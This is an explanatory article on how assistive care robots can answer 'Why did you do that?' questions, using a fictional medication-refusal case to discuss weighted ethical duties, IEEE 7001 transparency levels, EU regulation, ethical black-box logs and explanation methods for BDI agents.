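# Explanation modules for assistive robots: answering "Why did you do that?" when the robot's ethics are programmed or learned

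## What an explanation module is and why learned ethics complicate it

An explanation module is the part of a robot's software that answers people who ask why the robot did something. It draws on the robot's records and the reasoning that led to the action, and answers in speech, text or pictures. Assistive robots help people with daily living or care, at home or in a care setting. They remind people to take medicine, fetch things, watch for signs of illness and sometimes pass information to relatives or care workers. Some of these actions have an ethical side. A message to a relative, for example, can both protect someone's health and intrude on her privacy. To explain such an action, the module has to give the ethical rules or priorities behind it as well as the sensor readings. How hard this is depends a good deal on whether people wrote those priorities in advance or the robot learned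 them from examples, feedback or experience.

### Assistive robots in 2026

ElliQ, a tabletop companion from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head next to a touch screen. Older people use it in thousands of American homes, according to the Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026), and it reminds them of medicines and appointments. It also starts conversations without waiting for a command, and its maker told Fortune (2026) that it can help a user communicate with designated close relatives. A version for caregivers alerts them to significant changes in the older person's health or behaviour, according to The Robot Report.

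Hyodol is a soft talking doll that South Korean local authorities give to older people who live alone. The maker says about 14,500 are in use, according to The Straits Times' *AI dolls bring comfort to lonely seniors in ageing South Korea*. Some of the doll's speech comes from scripts the company wrote, and some from ChatGPT. Users agree beforehand that their welfare workers may receive certain recordings about topics such as sleep, mood, meals and pain.

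Stretch 4 is a wheeled base with a telescoping arm and a gripper. Its maker, Hello Robot, began selling it to researchers and developers in May 2026 for $29,950. According to the company's *Stretch Assist* page, individuals cannot yet buy one for their own use, but a small number can try it at home in a pilot programme. The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026) describes one used in the New Hampshire apartment of Brenda and Brian Marquis as part of a university laboratory's project. Brian has dementia. A programmed care protocol, which hangs on the couple's wall, sets out his exercise instructions, meal and medicine reminders, and evening routine. It also includes prompts to wash, which start only after he has entered the bathroom.

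### Why people need to ask about past actions

Brenda Marquis now goes out for groceries and leaves her husband with the robot. When she returns, she cannot tell whether the robot reminded him to drink, or why it skipped a reminder, and he may not remember. Much of what an assistive robot does happens out of sight of someone it matters to. A message to a relative or welfare worker is the extreme case, because the person it is about may not learn of it until someone calls.

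*Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (2025) reports on workshops that Higgins, Potter and colleagues held in Britain in 2022 with older people, carers and health professionals. Participants accepted monitoring if it suited the user's needs and frailty, and they wanted the user to keep control of the robot. They also wanted a robot that reminds someone to take medication to confirm that the person has taken it. These wishes conflict when someone declines a tablet, because the robot detects the refusal and has to respond to it in some way. The sample was small and self-selected, and the requirements drawn from the workshops do not include answering "why" questions. Participants' comments about control suggest that people need such answers. This inference is fairly safe, because nobody can sensibly adjust a robot's monitoring without knowing what the present setting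 made it do.

### The running case

In this fictional example, Mrs Hall is 82 and lives at home with an assistive robot. At 18:00 the robot reminds her to take a tablet, and she refuses. It reminds her again at 18:30, and she refuses again. At 19:00 it messages her daughter. Mrs Hall finds out and asks the robot, "Why did you tell my daughter?"

At 19:00 the robot had three options. The table shows how each option affects three duties. A duty is one ethical consideration that a system scores. The scale runs from −2 (a serious violation of the duty) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (strong support). The numbers, like Mrs Hall, are fictional.

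| Option at 19:00 | Preventing harm | Respecting autonomy | Doing good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the daughter | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| Accept the refusal | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Remind Mrs Hall again | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Telling the daughter and accepting the refusal both add up to 0, while another reminder adds up to −1, so simple addition does not explain the message. Something else has to break the tie, possibly a ranking. The robot would tell the daughter if preventing harm came first and accept the refusal if autonomy did.

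It could also be a set of weights, with *h* for preventing harm, *a* for autonomy and *g* for doing good. Telling the daughter then scores *h* − 2*a* + *g*, accepting the refusal scores −*h* + 2*a* − *g*, and giving another reminder scores −*a*. The first two scores are opposites, so one of them is always at least zero, and the reminder never wins if autonomy has a positive weight. The robot therefore tells the daughter exactly when *h* + *g* is greater than 2*a*. If all three weights start at 1, doubling the weight on preventing harm makes telling the daughter win by 1 to −1, while doubling the weight on autonomy instead makes accepting the refusal win by 2 to −2.

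So the two refusals are only part of the answer to Mrs Hall's question. The robot sent the message because its software also weighted her safety and benefit far enough above her autonomy, and she may well want to know who decided that.

### The 2017 proposal

The term "explanation module" comes from *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), a position paper by nine philosophers and engineers. The paper proposed that assisted living systems should have a "Why did you do that?" button. When someone presses it, the explanation module generates an explanation of the robot's previous action, perhaps in synthesised speech. The IEEE 7001 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems later took up the same idea. The paper also describes a more ambitious version that would let a user ask "What would you do?" and watch the robot simulate a situation that has not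 happened yet.

The proposal makes three claims in a few lines. For a system with a fixed set of responses, the module "should be relatively easy to implement". For a system that learns its ethics, the work "could be challenging". Both kinds of system need a module and an interface designed with great care for users without technical training. The proposal was not based on a working module, and its first two claims are hedged, so these are informed predictions that had not been tested by experiment.

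Fixed responses look easy to explain. A developer can list every response in the care protocol and its trigger, and write a one-sentence explanation for each. When somebody asks, the module looks up the last response and reads out its explanation. For the Marquis robot's washing prompt, the explanation would be that Brian had entered the bathroom.

Perception is a weak point even in this simple case. Charisi and colleagues point out that most real robots use machine learning at least to turn camera images and other signals into usable facts, and expect the opacity of those methods to cause trouble whether the learning is in the ethics or only in the lower levels. If Brenda went into the bathroom and the sensors mistook her for her husband, the module's explanation would give the robot's reason correctly but be wrong about what happened. Similarly, Mrs Hall's robot has to classify something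 she said or did as a refusal before any ethical rule applies.

### Programmed and learned ethics

Programmed ethics are rules or priorities that people write before the robot is used and that its experience does not change. In Mrs Hall's case, a designer might write "preventing harm outranks respecting autonomy" into the software. Charisi and colleagues describe a working example in which a software agent has a complete ranking of abstract principles, such as doing no harm and not damaging property. Other components label each possible action with the principles it would violate, and the agent picks the least unethical action according to the ranking.

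Programs of this type are often BDI agents, named for the beliefs (what the program treats as true), desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has adopted) that they store as explicit statements. A BDI agent in Mrs Hall's home might hold the belief "tablet refused twice", the goal "Mrs Hall takes her medicine" and the intention "message the daughter". Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in their review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, call explanation straightforward for such agents because the reasoning is already in symbols and a log can keep every past belief, goal and action. The module then picks from the log the beliefs and goals that led to the action, though not all of them will help the listener. This is the best support for the optimistic half of the 2017 prediction.

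Learned ethics are rules, weights or tendencies that a system acquires from examples, feedback or experience. Mrs Hall's robot might learn its values for *h*, *a* and *g* from users' approval or rejection of a few hundred of its earlier choices. Charisi and colleagues discuss a system that works out a general rule from cases in which one action is more ethical than another. Each action has whole-number scores for features like harm, benefit and respect for autonomy, much as in the table above. In another system, a program gets a reward for the right choice and a penalty for the wrong one until it tends to choose well.

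That variety makes "learned ethics" too broad a category to predict how hard a robot's decisions will be to explain. The program that derives a rule from cases can display the rule and the cases it came from, and the 2017 paper cites it as an early example of explainable machine ethics. A neural network, by contrast, may give separate weights to a million features of a situation, and any explanation short enough for a person to follow will name only a handful of them. That is why researchers disagree about whether such simplified explanations mislead.

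A robot that keeps learning is also harder to explain, even when the learned part is small and readable. The weights that led it to send the message at 19:00 may have changed by the time Mrs Hall asks about it. A module that consults the current weights could then give her a clear account of how the robot would decide now, rather than how it decided at 19:00. The module needs a saved copy of the 19:00 weights, whereas a robot with programmed ethics can use its current ranking because that never changes.

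The two sides of the 2017 contrast can also overlap, because a robot with "a fixed set of responses" can be one that "learns its ethics". Mrs Hall's robot has exactly three responses to choose from, so it meets the first description. If its weights came from feedback, it meets the second as well. Conversely, a robot with a strictly programmed ranking might assemble long plans that no developer ever listed, and a prepared sentence for each response would not explain them. The easy case requires a short list of responses and a choice among them that a person can read. The line between programmed and learned ethics is also blurred, because someone has to decide which features a learning system uses. Charisi and colleagues argue that this decision is already, to some extent, a choice of moral theory. For example, a robot that never receives information about privacy will not learn to respect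 it.

### What counts as a good answer

A faithful explanation names what caused the action. "I messaged your daughter because you refused the tablet twice" is faithful if the two refusals caused the robot to send the message. A plausible explanation convinces the listener, whether or not it is faithful. "I messaged your daughter because you sounded unwell" might satisfy Mrs Hall even though her voice played no part in the decision.

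Many techniques produce the explanation after the decision, in a separate step, and Sado and colleagues note that such explanations need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision. Asking users whether they liked the explanation will not expose this problem, because people may like an explanation that doesn't help them. The same review cites an experiment by Hase and Bansal in which people's opinion of an explanation did not match how much it helped them. For an assistive robot, the risk is practical. If Mrs Hall wrongly believes that her voice gave her away, she may try to sound more cheerful when she needs to change the setting for refused tablets.

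A cause also differs from a justification, which is a reason why an action was right. "Two refusals and the 19:00 deadline triggered the message" gives a cause; "your daughter should know, because missing this tablet could harm you" gives a justification. Mrs Hall could be asking for either, or, given how people usually say such things, she may be complaining. Researchers do not always distinguish causes from justifications. Sado and colleagues call for a causal explanation of an agent's decisions in one place, but elsewhere describe the field's aim as robots that can justify their behaviour to a lay user.

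With programmed ethics, a single sentence can often give both the cause of a robot's action and its justification. If the software contains the rule "preventing harm outranks respecting autonomy" and the robot applied it, the rule helped cause the message to Mrs Hall's daughter and is also the reason the designers would give in its defence. If Mrs Hall disagrees with the rule, she is disagreeing with something that produced the message. With learned ethics, the cause and the justification can differ. Perhaps the robot learned to send such messages because most of the people who gave feedback were worried relatives, who tend to approve of being told. That would explain the message but justify it poorly. The module could still cite the dangers of missed medicine, and Mrs Hall could not tell that this reason had nothing to do with why her daughter got the message.

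## Deciding what the robot must answer and what it must record

Developers of an explanation module must first decide which questions the robot must answer, and then which facts it must save when it acts so that it can answer them later. If they never expected Mrs Hall to ask why the robot didn't simply remind her again, they will not have made it save the score for that option, and its explanation will lack that score however carefully it is worded.

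### Who asks and what they ask

Several people might question Mrs Hall's robot about the same evening, and each question depends on different information.

| Who asks | Example | Kind of question | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Hall | "Why did you tell my daughter?" | Why | The two refusals, the priorities in force and the choice |
| Care worker | "Why didn't you remind her a third time?" | Why not | The options that the robot rejected |
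| Daughter | "Why did you message me instead of leaving her alone?" | Why this instead of that | The scores of both options |
| Mrs Hall | "What would you do if I refused tomorrow?" | What would you do if | Decision software that it can run on imaginary facts |
| Accident investigator | "Why did it act at 19:00, and had it heard her correctly?" | Why, with evidence | Timed inputs, decisions, reasons and software versions |

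The daughter's question is contrastive, and the alternative in it, leaving her mother alone, is called the foil. People often don't state the foil. When Mrs Hall asks why the robot told her daughter, she may mean "instead of keeping quiet" or "instead of telling the nurse". The robot never had the option of telling a nurse, but the module can explain this only if the records list every option the robot had.

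"Why not" questions need the most planning because they concern things that didn't happen. If Brenda Marquis asks why the robot skipped a reminder, a log of completed actions will have no entry for it. The robot has to log every reminder when it falls due, including those it skips, and record why it skipped them. To answer "what would you do if" questions, it has to run its decision software with messaging switched off, because a question about a hypothetical refusal could otherwise send the daughter a message.

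*System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) repeats a list of user questions from DARPA, the American military's research agency. The list includes "why that and not something else", when the system succeeds or fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. The last question matters a great deal in a home. If Mrs Hall objects to the message, explaining the weights to her is of little use unless the robot also tells her who can change them.

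The requirements must also set out who may ask what. The daughter can reasonably ask about a message she received. If she asks what else her mother has refused this month, a full answer would disclose more than the message did. The robot therefore needs a way to check who is speaking before it answers.

### The levels in IEEE 7001

Developers can use IEEE 7001-2021, a standard published by the IEEE, an international engineering association, to set these requirements. According to its abstract, the standard covers assisted living robots and systems that use machine learning. It defines testable levels of transparency but gives designers no guidance on how to reach them.

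*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which rates a system's transparency from 0 (none) to 5, separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The table gives shortened versions of the levels for two of these groups.

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the situation around the robot |
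| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements, with dates and times |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that answers in speech or text | A log that follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for viewing the log |

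The published standard keeps the same groups, but its levels may differ from the draft's. The draft left level 5 for users undefined, while the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for every group. A developer who wants to claim a level should therefore use the published wording.

The draft defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that makes sense to the person receiving it. That definition rules out plausible but false explanations. Members of the working group disagreed about whether a plain log was enough or whether people needed an explanation in context. An explanation is the system's interpretation of events, and it can add errors or bias that the log does not contain. For an assistive robot it makes sense to have both, with the log available to anyone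 who needs to check the explanation.

Each level for investigators includes the ones below it, but a designer can offer users one function without the others. The levels for different groups are also independent, so a robot could have a "why did you just do that?" function but no log for investigators. Nobody could then check the answer it gave Mrs Hall. For ethical decisions, a developer should pair the "why" function with logged reasons, which is level 4 for investigators.

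A buyer learns very little from a bare claim of compliance. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a suitable manual and no other transparency features would qualify. Winfield, Booth and colleagues say that a proper statement of compliance gives the level reached for each group and the evidence for it.

### When a robot can do without a "why" function

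The same paper works through a specification for a fictional company, nextVac, that plans to sell a robot vacuum cleaner to hospitals and care homes. For users, nextVac requires a manual and an interactive online guide. It leaves out the "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if…?" functions because the robot has few behaviours and does not need a complex interface. Lights and sounds will show what the robot is doing. For investigators, nextVac requires a standard log of high-level decisions but not the reasons for them, since the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. The log will contain no personal data.

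This is a useful model because nextVac has to write down why it does not need the higher levels. But the argument about the number of behaviours does not apply well to assistive robots. Mrs Hall's robot has only three options at 19:00, and it could show a different light for each. She could tell from the light that the robot had sent a message, but not that it had put her safety ahead of her autonomy. A vacuum cleaner, by contrast, rarely needs to explain why it turned away from a chair. The need for a "why" function depends on whether people can work out the reason for an action from what they can see, and on how much the action matters to them.

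Winfield, Booth and colleagues recommend basing the choice of levels on an ethical risk assessment. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a method for this in the British standard BS 8611, which lists 20 ethical hazards and risks. It contrasts BS 8611 with ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, which covers dangers such as battery charging and incorrect autonomous decisions but not ethical hazards. A developer who assessed only physical safety could easily overlook the robot's message to Mrs Hall's daughter, because sending it harms nobody physically.

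### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Annex III includes a requirement for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy, which in practice mostly means machines that learn. Where relevant, they must communicate their planned actions to operators in an understandable way, "such as what it is going to do and why".

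Unlike the "Why did you do that?" button, this duty concerns planned actions. If it applied to Mrs Hall's robot, the robot might have to tell her at 18:59 that it was about to message her daughter, but it would not have to answer her question the next morning. The regulation defines operators as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. Mrs Hall probably qualifies, but her daughter, who only receives messages, probably does not. A robot that never learns would fall outside this duty, although its decisions may well be easier to explain. Under Annex III, manufacturers who cannot meet a requirement with current technology must come as close to it as possible.

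The regulation also requires records. Self-evolving machines must be able to record how their safety software makes decisions, and the data must remain available for one year. For machinery more generally, a log of interventions and new versions of safety software must cover the five years after each upload. Both records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, not to answer users' questions. A message about a tablet is also unlikely to count as a safety function of the machine, so the developer of Mrs Hall's robot would need a separate log to answer her questions.

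The regulation covers powered assemblies with at least one moving part, so it clearly applies to a wheeled care-home robot with an arm, but not to a talking doll with no moving parts. It is less clear whether it covers robots for private homes. It excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use" that already fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, but its list of definitions does not include "household appliance". It also excludes machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, but that would be a weak argument for exempting a robot kept in someone's flat.

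Two provisions of the EU's AI Act bear on explanations, and both concern systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions and make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. Article 86 lets people obtain an explanation from an organisation that has used certain high-risk systems to make a decision about them. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 comes closer to Mrs Hall's question than anything in the Machinery Regulation, but it covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which do not include reminding people to take medicine.

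In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk requirements, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 took effect as scheduled on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until the later dates, so people will probably find the article difficult to use before December 2027.

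The date depends on the robot. Emotion recognition is on the Act's list, so a robot that infers sadness from a resident's face or voice could come under Article 13 in December 2027. If a care provider based a significant decision on that inference, Article 86 could apply as well. The National Law Review names medical devices among the regulated products with a separate date, so a robot that legally counts as a medical device could come under Article 13 in August 2028 if its AI meets the Act's test for high-risk products.

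The Omnibus moved machinery out of the group of products to which Article 13 applies directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalents of the AI Act's requirements, including those on transparency and automatic logging, to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the practical effect will depend on what these additions contain. For a robot like Mrs Hall's, which reminds people and sends messages, none of these provisions clearly requires an answer to "Why did you tell my daughter?" The developer would include that function by choice or because a customer asked for it.

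### The ethical black box

The Machinery Regulation sets retention periods but does not list the fields that a log should contain. To choose them, a developer can use designs for an ethical black box, a recorder modelled on the aircraft flight recorder that stores a robot's inputs, decisions and reasons for later investigation. Charisi and colleagues proposed that the recorder should also store the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, the component that checks possible actions against ethical rules. As an example of what happens without such data, the IEEE Standards Association cites driverless cars, whose event recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

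*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents version 0.1 of a draft open standard. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the project had by then built and tested several recorders, including ones for the small e-puck robot and a robot called MIRO.

The draft uses three types of record. One metadata record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person with contact details. One other record gives the number of stored entries and the dates and times of the oldest and newest. The rest are robot data records, which can hold battery level, movements, sensor readings, sound, camera images, commands and replies. Each record has a date, a time to the millisecond and a checksum (a short code that reveals accidental damage to the data). Robot data records also include the time on the robot's own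 clock, in case it differs from the recorder's.

The most important field for an explanation module contains a four-digit decision code and, if available, a reason. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and the reason is "obstacle detected". The whole field is optional, so a recorder could follow the draft and still omit every ethical decision. The manufacturer or operator decides what the codes mean, so an investigator would need a list of their meanings.

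The draft also lacks a reliable way to record which software version made a decision. Its optional field for the robot's version is in the single metadata record, so after an update it would describe the new version and not necessarily the one that made an earlier decision. The draft has no dedicated field for the version of a machine learning model or a set of ethical rules. A developer could put both in the free field that manufacturers may add to each robot data record. For a robot that keeps learning, the version number also has to identify the copy of the model saved at the time.

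An explanation module cannot simply read from the black box. Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder never affects the robot's behaviour. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues suggest that a black box could support "Why did you just do that?" questions, but acknowledge in a footnote that a robot reading its own recorder would break this rule. One solution is for the robot to write each decision twice, once to the sealed recorder and once to a log that the explanation module can read. In a dispute, an investigator could compare the two. The checksum would not be enough to detect deliberate changes, because anyone who altered a record could recalculate the type the draft calls for. A digital signature would give better protection.

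Even a complete recording leaves some questions unanswered. The black box can show that the robot classified Mrs Hall's words as a refusal, but not whether she had already taken the tablet from another packet. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues describe using its data as part of a wider investigation, which in this case would include asking Mrs Hall.

### Storage and privacy

Storing decisions takes very little space. If the robot records 2,000 decision events a day, including minor ones such as choosing a route around a chair, and each takes 500 bytes, the record grows by 1 MB a day. Continuous video at 2 megabits per second takes 21.6 GB a day, as much as about 59 years of decision events.

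Still images fall in between. The draft open standard suggests that a robot might save a camera image every 10 seconds, and its example uses an image of 307,200 bytes. That makes 8,640 images a day, or about 2.7 GB. The draft stores images as hexadecimal text, which needs two characters for each byte, so the daily total would be about 5.3 GB.

The draft sets no fixed retention period. When the recorder is full, new records overwrite the oldest, so these figures determine how long a record lasts. If video and decisions shared 32 GB of storage, the video would overwrite Mrs Hall's 19:00 decision in about a day and a half. The robot could not answer a question about it three days later, even though the decision took up almost no space. The developer should give decisions their own storage so that other data cannot overwrite them.

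Privacy is a better reason than cost to limit what the robot keeps. The draft has fields for microphone recordings and camera images but no privacy rules for them. In a home, these recordings and images could include visitors, phone calls and people getting dressed. Even a small text log can be sensitive, since Mrs Hall's refusals are information about her health. The Omnibus leaves EU data protection law in force alongside the AI Act. Winfield, Booth and colleagues recognise the conflict between transparency and privacy in the IEEE standard. They give the example of a fictional robot teddy bear, where explaining the toy's behaviour could reveal personal information about the child who owns it.

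Saving less data also makes some mistakes impossible to find. If the robot records only "refusal", nobody can later check whether it misheard. A transcript helps, but it may contain the same speech recognition error, so only the audio would show what was said. One compromise is to keep a few seconds of audio around each reply for a short time and delete it unless Mrs Hall disputes what happened. She and anyone else whose voice may be recorded have to know about the recording.

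### A specification and log for Mrs Hall's robot

A short specification for Mrs Hall's robot could read as follows. The retention periods are assumptions.

1. Answer "why", "why not" and "why this instead of that" questions about any decision from the past 90 days, using the records and settings from the time of the decision.
2. Answer "what would you do if" questions by simulation, with all outgoing messages switched off.
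3. Save each reminder that falls due, each reply, every option with its scores, and the chosen action.
4. Save the version of the ethical settings and speech software with each decision, together with the name of whoever approved the settings. If the settings are learned, keep a copy of the model.
5. Keep decision records for 90 days and ten-second audio clips of replies for seven days. Do not store video.
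6. Let Mrs Hall hear any record about herself. Let her daughter ask only about messages she received, and let care workers ask about medicines. Give investigators the full log with Mrs Hall's consent or where the law allows it.
7. Announce each message before sending it if the robot learns and the Machinery Regulation applies.

The 90-day limit leaves time to raise a concern at a care review every three months, and at 1 MB a day the decision records would take up only 90 MB. The specification includes both the "why" and "what would you do if" functions. The second could have prevented the argument. Winfield, Booth and colleagues use a forgotten medicine as an example of a "what would you do if" question. If Mrs Hall had asked a similar question in advance, she could have learned that two refusals might lead to a message and asked someone to change the setting.

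The log below uses the version of the case that weights preventing harm at 2 and the other two duties at 1. The details it adds are fictional too. A BDI agent could write such entries as it adopts and completes its plans, while other robots would need separate logging code.

| Time | Event | Saved details |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00:00 | Reminder | Tablet due; first spoken reminder |
| 18:00:12 | Reply | "No, I don't want it"; classified as refusal, confidence 0.96 |
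| 18:30:00 | Reminder | Tablet still due; second spoken reminder |
| 18:30:09 | Reply | "I said no"; classified as refusal, confidence 0.94 |
| 19:00:00 | Decision | Tell daughter +1; accept refusal −1; remind again −1. Chosen: tell daughter |
| 19:00:00 | Settings | *h* = 2, *a* = 1, *g* = 1; ethics version 7, approved by care manager on 2 March; speech software 4.2 |
| 19:00:02 | Message | To daughter: "Your mother has refused her 18:00 tablet twice." |

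With this log, the module can tell the care worker that another reminder scored −1 while telling the daughter scored +1. It can also tell the daughter how accepting the refusal scored against telling her. It can tell Mrs Hall that her two refusals led to the message because the settings gave preventing harm twice the weight of her autonomy, and that the care manager approved those settings on 2 March. The log does not include the care manager's reasons, so if Mrs Hall asks why her safety should count for twice as much as her autonomy, the module can give the manager's actual justification only if the manager wrote it down when approving the weights.

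## Answering "why" from the robot's goals and plans

A log like Mrs Hall's contains the facts for an answer, but the explanation module must pick out the ones that led to the message. If a BDI agent makes the robot's decisions, the module can use fixed rules to do this. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, who wrote the 2017 proposal with seven others, helped to build a prototype of its "Why did you do that?" button. Michael Winikoff has since published a method for questions that name an alternative, such as "Why didn't you just remind me again?"

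### The "Why did you do that?" button

In *The “Why did you do that?” Button* (2020), Koeman, Dennis and colleagues started from a debugging tool that records the main events in a BDI program as it runs, so that a programmer who notices something odd can look back for the cause. They moved the tool into a Java toolkit for BDI programming languages and built explanations for one of them, Gwendolen.

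A Gwendolen program consists mostly of plans. Each plan has a trigger (a new belief or goal), a guard (a condition that must follow from the agent's beliefs and goals) and a list of steps. A step can add a goal, change a belief or carry out an action. The agent repeatedly picks one of its intentions, finds the plans that fit, chooses one, carries out the next step and then checks its sensors for new beliefs. It can have several intentions in progress and switch between them.

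The recorder logs an event whenever the agent creates, selects or changes an intention, finds that a guard is true, lists the applicable plans, chooses a plan or acts. In Gwendolen, changes to beliefs and goals appear in the trace as new or changed intentions. Storing changes rather than the agent's whole state at every step limits the slowdown, and the recorder can still reconstruct the state at any point. The trace is still long. In one example, adding the single goal "the robot is holding rubble" takes about half a dozen entries. If each of the 2,000 daily decisions assumed earlier for Mrs Hall's robot needed ten entries of 500 bytes, the trace would grow by 10 MB a day, or 900 MB in 90 days, which is still practical to store.

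A function called *why* explains an event by searching backwards for the most recent event that could have led to it. It explains an action by the plan that contained it, and the choice of a plan by its guard and trigger. It usually traces a goal to an earlier plan that added it. It traces a belief to perception, to an earlier plan or to the beliefs the programmer supplied at the start. The function uses each intention's identification number to stay within the right intention. Otherwise it might explain the message sent to Mrs Hall's daughter by a plan for drawing the curtains that happened to run just before.

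Suppose Mrs Hall's robot has two relevant plans. At 19:00, the first adds the goal of dealing with the evening tablet if the robot believes she has refused twice. The second responds to that goal by messaging her daughter if the robot believes the daughter is reachable. The table shows how a user could trace the chain back from the message.

| Question | What the function finds | Answer |
|---|---|---|
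| Why did you message my daughter? | The plan that contained the message, with its guard and trigger | "I chose a plan that included messaging her, because I believed she was reachable and I had the goal of dealing with your evening tablet." |
| Why did you have that goal? | The plan that added the goal, with its guard and trigger | "I chose a plan that included that goal, because I believed you had refused twice and it was 19:00." |
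| Why did you believe I had refused twice? | A belief that came from perception | "I perceived it." |

By default, an explanation stops at the reason for choosing a plan or creating an intention, and the user has to ask for more. In the prototype, someone who asks why the robot lifted the rubble can click on part of the answer to find out why it believed it was at position (5, 5). Mrs Hall's first answer would stop after the first row and leave out the refusals, which are probably what she most needs to hear about. The developer could add "refused twice" to the guard of the plan that sends the message, so that the first answer mentions the refusals while the robot behaves as before. Developers therefore have to write plans with the explanations in mind.

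The agent stores a belief in a logical form such as `refused(tablet, 2)`, which most people would not want to read, so a predicate dictionary translates it into ordinary language. For example, Koeman and colleagues translate `state(X)` as "the robot is in state X", and a separate translation turns the programming symbol `+!` into "added the goal". For Mrs Hall, a developer might translate `refused(tablet, N)` as "you refused the tablet N times". The developer writes one entry for each type of belief, goal or action, and the module combines them, so nobody has to prepare a sentence for every situation. "I understood you to refuse" may be better wording than "you refused", which presents the speech software's interpretation as a fact and leaves no room for a mistake.

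*A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating explanations at several levels of abstraction, because a developer looking for a bug needs more technical detail than a user does.

The button was only a prototype, and Koeman and colleagues did not formally evaluate it with users. They tried it on tutorial programs and on an agent that chooses routes for a drone inspecting an oil rig. The drone agent's developers said the explanations would be useful to its intended users, who are experts in drones and offshore inspection. Their opinion is weak evidence of how well the button would serve someone like Mrs Hall. The team also switched on tracing, without adapting it, for a second language, a Python library running on a small robot. The trace captured the main events but was harder to read because nobody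 had written formatting for that language's plans. The recorder therefore transfers fairly easily, but making its answers readable takes work for each language and application.

The prototype could answer why the robot performed an action, held a belief or had a goal. Koeman and colleagues left "why not" questions for later. The prototype also gave explanations only when somebody asked. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) looks at when such robots should explain themselves.

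### Desires, beliefs and valuings

To explain why the robot did not remind Mrs Hall again, the module needs information about what else the robot could have done. The trace lists the applicable plans, but the *why* function does not use the ones that the agent passed over. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) takes the alternatives from a goal-plan tree, a diagram of the ways an agent can achieve its goals. Actions are at the ends of the branches, with goals above them. Some goals require the agent to complete every branch below them, in sequence or in any order. Others require it to choose one branch, and each option can have a condition that must be true before the agent can choose it.

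The tree has three types of choice. In a "one" choice, the agent can pick any option whose condition is true. In a "sone" choice, it goes through the options in a fixed order and takes the first one whose condition is true. In an "xone" choice, the conditions are mutually exclusive, so at most one can be true at a time.

An explanation is a set of factors, each of which is a desire, a belief or a valuing. A desire is a goal that the action served. A belief is a condition that made the action possible or ruled out another option. A valuing is a preference for the chosen option over another available option. These concepts come from research on how people explain their own behaviour. In a survey reported in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023), people were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings.

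Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee. It can get bad but free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, decent free coffee from the office of a colleague called Ann if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop if it has money. To use the kitchen, it can take its own staff card or someone else's. On this occasion Ann is out, the agent has money and both cards are available. The agent takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. If somebody asks, "Why did you get your own card?", the method gives six factors:

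1. Desire: the agent wanted kitchen coffee.
2. Belief: it had its own card.
3. Belief: a staff card was available.
4. Belief: Ann was not in her office.
5. Valuing: it preferred its own card to someone else's.
6. Valuing: it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The general goal of getting coffee is missing because the method leaves out any goal that involves a choice. The reasoning is that "I want kitchen coffee" already tells the listener more than "I want coffee".

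Suppose the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of someone else's?" The agent could have got coffee from the kitchen with either card, so its reasons for choosing the kitchen no longer matter. The explanation leaves out factors 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the answer is that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

In general, the method finds the lowest goal in the tree that is above both the action and the foil. In this example, that is the goal of getting a staff card, where the agent chose between its own and someone else's. The method keeps the agent's reasons for that choice and any goals and conditions further down the branch the agent took. It drops everything higher up, because those factors apply equally to the action and the foil.

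It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff assumes that someone who asks about one action was not surprised by the earlier ones. That assumption is reasonable for someone who watched the whole sequence, but less so for someone like Brenda Marquis, who was out at the time.

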